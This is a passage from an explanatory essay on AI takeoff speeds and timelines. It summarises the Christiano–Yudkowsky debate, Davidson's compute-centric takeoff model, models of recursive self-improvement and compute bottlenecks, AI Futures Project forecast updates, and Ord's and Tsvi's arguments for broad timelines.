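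Christiano answered that if some system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. He also argued that if a world-ending AI could appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky thought regulation and general sluggishness explained why such products didn't.

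They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI that was mediocre at improving AI to come well before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last only a month or even an hour, and returned to his reactor comparison, in which moving k from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Alexander was not convinced, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work although only the professor can solve the hardest problems. He argued that there must likewise be levels of ability at which an AI could do two thirds of AI research but not all of it. That is a good reason to expect a middle stage, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could calculate how quickly AI would get through it.

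### The search for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that they should make predictions to test whose view worked better, but they found this very hard. Christiano suggested predicting the income from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. He expected that income to start below $10 million a year and double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. He was willing to bet against Christiano's particular growth curve but did not predict a different one.

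Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, but consistent with his view. Bets on growth were also flawed because Yudkowsky would win only if powerful AI arrived without that growth, and by then he might have no time to collect. Until then, both men expected the world to look much the same.

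Early in 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year through 2025.

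Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that systems from OpenAI and Google both scored 35 points out of 42 that July. Both solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, so the outcome to which Christiano had given a 4% chance did not occur. Yudkowsky won, and under the scoring Christiano had proposed, he gained one bit of credit because he had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had.

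Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he also said the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

The medal was also a small step from what earlier models could do. *We Didn't Learn Much From the IMO*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best model released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the harder problems and earned significant partial credit on two easier ones when given four attempts at each problem. So Christiano had underestimated how soon an AI would win gold, but the final progress toward it was gradual, much as he would have expected.

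### Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff

Christiano's essay gave reasons for continuity but no way to calculate how long a takeoff would last. Tom Davidson tried to calculate this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority. In a world economy of $100 trillion a year, about half of output pays for human labour, so AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

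The model ranks every AI by its effective compute. For the largest training run in a given year,

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips twice as cheap and budgets twice as large, effective compute grows eightfold. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible.

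He then estimated how fast developers would cross that gap. A simple calculation that ignored any help from AI gave eight years, since effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years. Modelling human investment in more detail made the takeoff longer, and adding AI's contribution to research and the economy made it much shorter.

| Version of the estimate | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
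| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Human investment modelled in more detail, no help from AI | about 12 years |
| AI's contribution added | about 5 years |
| Median over many combinations of uncertain inputs | about 3 years |

The tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it contributes. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a formula that Davidson's model also uses. In a simplified form,

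$$Y = \left[\,sA^{\rho} + (1-s)H^{\rho}\,\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where Y is research output, s is the share of tasks that AI does, A is the effort going into those tasks and H is the human effort going into the rest. All three quantities Y, A and H start at 1. The number ρ expresses how well plenty of one kind of effort makes up for a shortage of the other. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives his value as −0.5, which means that bottlenecks matter a good deal.

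With that value, unlimited AI effort would raise output only 1.6-fold if it covered 20% of tasks, but fourfold at 50% and a hundredfold at 90%. Output rises continuously in this calculation, with most of the acceleration coming as AI approaches covering all tasks.

Davidson's own estimate of takeoff time also had a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He widened the range partly to allow for discontinuities that the model can't represent. The model assumes that abilities improve continuously with research effort, and that developers reach AGI by scaling up and improving existing methods without a new paradigm. Because it assumes continuity, the model can show how fast a continuous takeoff could be, but it isn't evidence that takeoff will be continuous. It also leaves out shortages of training data and delays in deploying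 new systems.

### Which assumptions have changed

The model included a "wake-up", a moment when investors realize how much AI matters and spending starts to grow much faster. Davidson put it around 2034. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* already called that date far too conservative in 2023 and suggested that investors were waking up gradually.

Forecasters who updated the model in 2025 changed two other inputs. Based on measurements by Epoch AI, they raised the annual growth in leading models' effective compute from 2.5-fold to about twelvefold. This moved the central date for automating the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. They also estimated that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, rather than the 10³⁶ Davidson had assumed.

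Together, the two changes gave a central date of late 2028 and an average of about 2030 across faster and slower cases. The first change is based on data, while the second is based on a guess about a small percentage, for which the forecasters thought anything from 1% to 10% was defensible. Their most aggressive case had AI automating the whole economy in 2026, which has not happened.

Epoch AI has also built a successor, *GATE* (2025), which adds the cost of expanding chip production and other capital quickly. This cost slows growth. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, before AI produces much of value, because investors would be paying for the automation they expected later. If that is right, a takeoff would show up in spending well before it showed up in Christiano's measure.

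### What continuity implies for dates

*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff should on average finish at an earlier date than a sudden one, because weaker AI helps to build stronger AI.

Yudkowsky had objected to a version of this argument in 2021. The claim that a gradual takeoff brings larger effects sooner assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date in both views, but they needn't agree on that date. Gradual progress may start earlier and still reach superintelligence later. So someone who expected an insight in 2070 would predict powerful AI sooner if they came to believe that progress is continuous, while someone who expected the insight next year would predict it later.

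The first effect is larger for a forecaster who spreads their probability over the whole century. Davidson's model gives a rough estimate of its size. It used the same assumptions about the computation needed for AGI as an earlier forecast by Cotra, but added AI's help with research and allowed for higher spending, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

The date of AGI may in turn affect the speed of takeoff, though researchers disagree about the direction. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. In Davidson's model, however, takeoff is faster if AGI is easy to build, because the largest training run would still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, and developers could cross much of the gap just by buying more. They have less room to do this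 as training runs take up more of the world's supply.

The past two years fit some of Christiano's predictions. Programming assistants have improved step by step, as he said they would, and by late 2025 staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that AI had started to speed up their research. By then, the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, nearly the size of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier industry that grew so fast levelled off long before reaching that size, so the extrapolation is weak evidence about the date.

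Christiano's larger claim, that AI short of superintelligence will transform the economy, has not yet come true. Revenue of $20 billion is about 0.02% of world output, and although AI is worth more to users than they pay for it, world output still grows at about 3% a year. Christiano can say that the large effects are still to come. Yudkowsky expected useful AI to leave output almost unchanged, so these figures fit his view at least as well. A new technology can even lower output at first, because firms spend time and money reorganizing before they benefit.

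Today's slow growth limits which forecasts are consistent with each other. If world output began growing at 19% a year in January 2027, the four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires for a slow takeoff would end in December 2030, and a one-year doubling could follow in 2031 at the earliest. Anyone who expects output to double within 2029 therefore expects a fast takeoff by that test, however smooth the graphs of AI's abilities look. In November 2026, Christiano called a takeover within three years a high risk, and that too would be a fast takeoff if it brought growth of that kind. Davidson's measure allows earlier dates because it tracks what AI could do if organizations used it, and AI could be doing most AI research before the rest of the economy had changed much.

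## The view that AI research will speed itself up without any single breakthrough

AI companies increasingly use AI to do the research that produces better AI. Some forecasters expect this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, to cause a fast takeoff without any single breakthrough. In their strongest scenario, a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even without more chips or human researchers.

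*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why machines that can design better machines might not set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Most technologies help to improve themselves, but new ideas tend to get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a steady pace of improvement has required more and more research effort. AI that does research adds to that effort, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

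### How long each doubling takes

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips never changes. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The returns to research, written r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If E is efficiency and Q is the total research so far, then

$$E \propto Q^{r}$$

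For E to double, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but twice as many AIs are working on it. Dividing one by the other shows how the time per doubling changes:

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If r is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before and takes 0.71 times as long, so an endless series of doublings would take 3.4 times as long as the first. If r is 1.07, each doubling takes 0.96 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 23 times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

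| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | no limit |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 2.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 7.4 months | 7.4 months |

An explosion can be self-sustaining without being sudden. Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient, and a self-sustaining loop at r = 1.07 completes them only five months sooner than a loop at r = 1, which never accelerates. Even a loop at r = 0.8, which slowly dies out, produces the same thousandfold gain in about six years.

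In the formula, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they partly duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce raised its useful output by only 41%, and the measured r already allowed for this, the threshold would still be r = 1. At r = 2, however, each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the one before, and the whole series would take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling.

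Mathematically, any r above 1 leads to infinite efficiency on a definite date, but real limits would end the process before then. At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the table would take four days, which would leave little time to train a new model with the improved algorithms. Some improvements also have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, which can get at most twice as fast if they already use half of a chip's capacity.

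### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple formula includes the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli (2026), of the research organization GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies a large enough number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

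He proves that, in his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly and then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour stays the same. The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

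where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_α is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The number σ describes bottlenecks, as ρ does in Davidson's model, but it runs from zero to one, and the remaining human tasks hold research back less as it rises.

Tadepalli divides the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of the staff of leading AI companies, 0.86, and gets 1.07. These rates mean that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and staff 2.4-fold. The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates, the highest of which is 13 times the lowest.

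Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from measurements by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. With σ at 0.61, this gives a capability return of 3.45.

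The 60% figure rests on only 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours. None took more than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the figure drops to about 30%. The capability return would then be about 1.4, which is still enough.

To see how the uncertainties combine, he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

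| | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. In another 37% of simulations, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. If researchers knew the growth rate of efficiency exactly, 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, compared with 24% if they knew all five of the other inputs. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth had one.

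The lower return also determines how fast an explosion would eventually become. Even at 2.21, the top of its interval, each doubling would take 68% as long as the last, so few of the simulations are much faster than the r = 2 row in the earlier table. For comparison, Tadepalli lists other researchers' estimates of the efficiency return, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. On this evidence, the feedback loop could realistically either fade slowly or accelerate quickly.

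Two things that Tadepalli leaves out could change the result in opposite directions. He counts only staff as research effort, although AI companies also use far more computing power for experiments each year. Including that computing power would put the growth rate of research effort at about 1.15 and the efficiency return at 0.8. On the other hand, AI might become better than any human at deciding what to research. He counts such a gain only as extra efficiency on one task, so his model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgment. The model also doesn't cover research without any humans, because it assumes that some tasks always remain for people.

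### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop by what each gain in AI capability adds to research. In their simplest calibration, progress sustains itself if

$$\text{returns to research} \times \frac{\text{growth in research effort}}{\text{gain in capability}} \times \frac{\text{gain in capability}}{\text{growth in efficiency}} > 1$$

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 points to a model's score, or 6.5 points for each factor of e (about 2.7). For the loop to sustain itself, each point must therefore increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than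 Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The best available figure is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the effect, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

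A loop below the threshold still matters while companies keep adding chips and staff. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, 9% per point would correspond to a k of about 0.6. An improvement from outside the loop would then lead to another 0.6 of an improvement, which would lead to another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the original. Progress could therefore become two or three times as fast as without the loop, but it would slow down again if companies stopped adding chips and staff.

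The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be worth more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. This increase suggests that AI has become much more valuable for research. But it also means that research effort is growing faster than before, so if efficiency doesn't speed up to match, the returns to research are falling.

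Forecasters differ widely about the result. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His prediction doesn't strictly conflict with the others, because an AI could build its successor without building it any faster.

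Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help with AI research "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The loop needs only the narrow ones. Researchers can automatically check whether an algorithm is faster, so AI can practise finding faster ones. AI might thus become extremely good at optimizing algorithms, programming and mathematics while improving slowly at most other useful work, which is messier and harder to check. Narrow progress could still improve broad abilities, for example if an AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

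AI may also speed up only part of the research, producing a growth spurt that soon fades. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% as much computing power as before. Even if AI makes it a million times as efficient, training still needs just over half, so overall efficiency never quite doubles. For growth to continue, AI would have to start improving the other process too.

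Revenue could strengthen the software loop, because better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make the next AI better. When Cunningham and colleagues include this route, its effect adds to that of the software loop, which no longer has to reach the threshold alone. But chips take time to build, so progress that depends on this route would accelerate more slowly than a pure software explosion.

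### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be waiting for their experiments to run. Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how serious this problem is. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024.

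Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies replace staff with computing power when staff become relatively more expensive. If it is above one, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, so an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then have started an explosion by themselves.

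The main calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold. Computing power had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per employee.

In another calculation, they assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

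The data are too weak to choose between the two, since there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This holds the number of large experiments constant, so the alternative calculation in effect only tests whether prices affected the number of staff. They acknowledge that the result of this calculation could be badly wrong. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and that final training runs used only 10%.

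Even if large experiments matter, AI companies could get around the bottleneck in several ways. Whitfill and Wu note that researchers can often learn from small experiments and extrapolate. If AI became better than people at this, the same chips would support more useful tests. AI could also design experiments more carefully and run only the most promising ones. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments.

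Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop improving AI once they outpace the available training computation. In that case, a software explosion would stall until someone built more chips. But they also suggest that companies may have discovered mostly large-scale improvements because they expected more computing power every year, and that they might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

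### Objections to growth that lasts

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement could produce fast growth for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it. Good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and computing hardware eventually meets physical limits. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but computers' performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly linearly.

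The estimates of r already account for ideas getting harder to find, which lowers r but still allows an explosion if r stays above one. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits Thorstad's point about slow growth, since each tenfold gain in efficiency adds only about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by asking how much each point helps research. Thorstad's objections are therefore reasons to doubt that the loop is strong enough, and they make endless growth very unlikely. They are weaker against a limited explosion that makes algorithms a thousand times as efficient and then stops.

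Experiments outside computers could slow the later stages of a takeoff. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents were better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but their tests took just as long. In a simulated physical domain, where most hypotheses were useless, a superintelligent agent finished almost nine times as fast as an ordinary one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in a digital domain where tests were a hundred times as fast.

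Intelligence can therefore be a large advantage without making progress fast. This result follows largely from Luuk's assumption that a smarter agent can't shorten a test, but a real superintelligence might replace some physical tests with simulations. His argument applies much less to AI research, most of which takes place on computers. If he is right, software could improve very quickly while new medicines, materials and weapons took much longer.

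### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built a detailed model that combines the feedback loop with a forecast of when it will become strong. The model simulates a leading AI company's research in three stages, including the growth of its chips and staff. Because many of the inputs are guesses, the group runs the model many times with different values.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of the company's programming and becomes an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff. The original version, from December 2025, started from the trend in METR's time horizon, used a guess of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and adjusted the trend for changes in investment and for AI's own contribution to research.

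Programming is only part of research, so the second stage concerns "research taste", the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary. Faster programming helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Better taste helps more, because the company learns more from each experiment.

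The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. In the fastest simulations, AI's taste improves so quickly that it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. The authors call this a "taste-only singularity". In other simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more chips.

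With Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model doesn't include AI's help with designing and producing chips or with automating the wider economy.

The AI Futures Project focuses on research taste because it expects taste to drive any explosion, whereas Tadepalli focuses on how cheaply AI can do research tasks. If experiments are scarce, running twice as many AI researchers would achieve little, but researchers who could learn twice as much from each experiment would double the pace of research. But taste is much harder to measure than the cost of running a model.

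The model has been revised several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added data on newer AI models and shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. It also moved the forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, largely because AI had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected.

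*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) relies less on time horizons than the authors' earlier forecasts did, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. It adds forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift forecast, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

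The August version also simulates the time needed to train each new AI. Previously, the model let a company use better algorithms immediately, without training a new system. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, correcting this made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. He estimated that the best human researchers get 4 times as much from an experiment as typical ones, up from his earlier estimate of 3.7 times.

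This approach concentrates probability in the years when AI takes over research, but it can still leave a long tail. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. He also gave it a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, even if nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

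The authors kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. In those simulations, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The authors all now expect one in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

This update deserves some caution. If an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the few simulations that match the observation doesn't correct it. The authors looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. They also based the update mainly on one estimate with a wide range. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

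The new figure doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues, which is growth of 15% in AI's speed-up per point on the Epoch index. One version of the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that the speed-up was 1.2 in May. If so, it rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in half a year while AI gained about 7 points, or roughly 5% per point. If research effort has to quadruple for progress to double, because some work is duplicated, the result is about 10% per point. At METR's upper figure of three times the past rate, that second calculation would give about 20%, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

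## The view that probability should stay spread over decades

Even forecasters who expect AI to take over research soon leave some probability for much later dates, as Lifland does for the years after 2070. Some writers think the spread of a forecast matters more than its median, because nobody has enough evidence to say which decade to expect. Others reply that AI companies can't keep multiplying their chips and staff for much longer, so the yearly chance of powerful AI is high now and will drop if it hasn't arrived by about 2030.

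### Ord's argument from disagreement

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He wants to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, which for him would include AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable.

Well-informed people still disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that the people who disagree are very unlikely to understand the question better. Ord finds this unreasonable, since among equals the other person understands it better about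 half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

Many of these experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's distribution has a similar shape but is broader, with a median of 2038. In every forecast in a set that Epoch AI summarized in 2023, the dates for a 10% chance and a 90% chance were at least 50 years apart.

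Disagreement supports a broad distribution only if people are predicting the same event, and Amodei and Erdil were not. AI could be smarter than almost everyone for years before companies used it to automate all remote work. Ord accepts that such differences make forecasts hard to compare, but notes that nearly everyone's timelines have shortened. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Many people known for long timelines now say 10 or 20 years, so forecasts still differ, but over a smaller range than before.

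A broad distribution can also have a pronounced peak. Ord's main example of a broad forecast is Kokotajlo's, which he divides by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the forecast event hasn't happened by January 2029, the chance that it happens in the following four years is 35 out of 72, or 49%. If it doesn't happen in those years either, the chance for the next term is 13 out of 37, or 35%, so the hazard rate rises and then falls.

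### Tsvi's argument from missing ideas

Ord's reasoning would apply to almost any question on which experts disagree. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi gives a reason specific to AI. Tsvi, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TsviBT, published the dialogue in July 2025 with Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who thought superintelligence might be only a few years away.

Tsvi thinks general intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas. Computer chips don't contain these ideas by default, so somebody has to find them, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them. He concludes that nobody knows how far away AGI is, so people should spread their probability over a long period.

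Byrnes expects one missing idea to be enough, while Tsvi leaves the number open. The date depends heavily on that number. If researchers found one such idea every ten years on average, and each depended on the one before, one missing idea would take about ten years and five would take about fifty.

He also thinks AI is unlikely to make the research that leads to AGI much more than twice as fast. He writes that most people never have an idea of this importance, a lucky person has one, and only a great genius has several, and that ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't contradict his view, because Tsvi made almost no claim about how fast AI companies could do their existing work. He gave that work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

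Demski answered that he could already talk to his computer much as he would to a person, and that this looks like strong evidence that researchers have many of the ideas. Tsvi replied that people conclude from this that language models are surprisingly intelligent, but they should also conclude that conversation needs less general intelligence than they had thought. He compared the trend in AI to carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight. Vehicles kept getting more powerful, but adding horses did not lead to today's vehicles.

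Demski preferred to compare AI's abilities to water rising behind a dam. The water had risen exponentially for a long time while it was less than an inch deep, and now it was several feet deep. Tsvi answered that the recent rise came from a second dam upstream, now fully open, by which he meant that language models had improved by absorbing what humans had written, which developers could do only once. Demski expected the gains from this source to continue for some time. He also thought they might lead to another surge, because AI that could find and combine every existing research idea would speed up research even if it produced no original ideas.

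Both agreed that a bridge becomes far more likely once people are trying to build one. But Tsvi pointed out that this doesn't show when they will finish. To predict that they will need only a few years, a forecaster would have to know what the first bridge requires and have seen a proof of concept for its core elements.

Tsvi's argument supports a wide distribution better than it supports his low figure for 2030. Someone who has no idea how many insights are missing can't rule out that the number is one, or even zero. A figure below 4% also depends on his belief that today's models lack something important. He says they do badly on truly novel tasks, need far more data than people, and can't use what they know the way a person with the same knowledge could.

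These beliefs are easier to test than the number of missing ideas. Tsvi predicted that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or do insightful science on their own. When a commenter later asked whether AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little. He distinguishes proving something new from inventing a concept that mathematicians adopt. AI has since solved much more famous problems, so his case now depends heavily on that distinction.

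Another commenter also doubted short timelines, but because language models were bad at acting on their own. This commenter would have accepted short timelines with at least 75% confidence if models became competent agents. The suggested test was whether AI could complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. AI now often completes tasks of that length, so someone who held a broad distribution for this reason should have narrowed it.

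### The case for a drop after 2030

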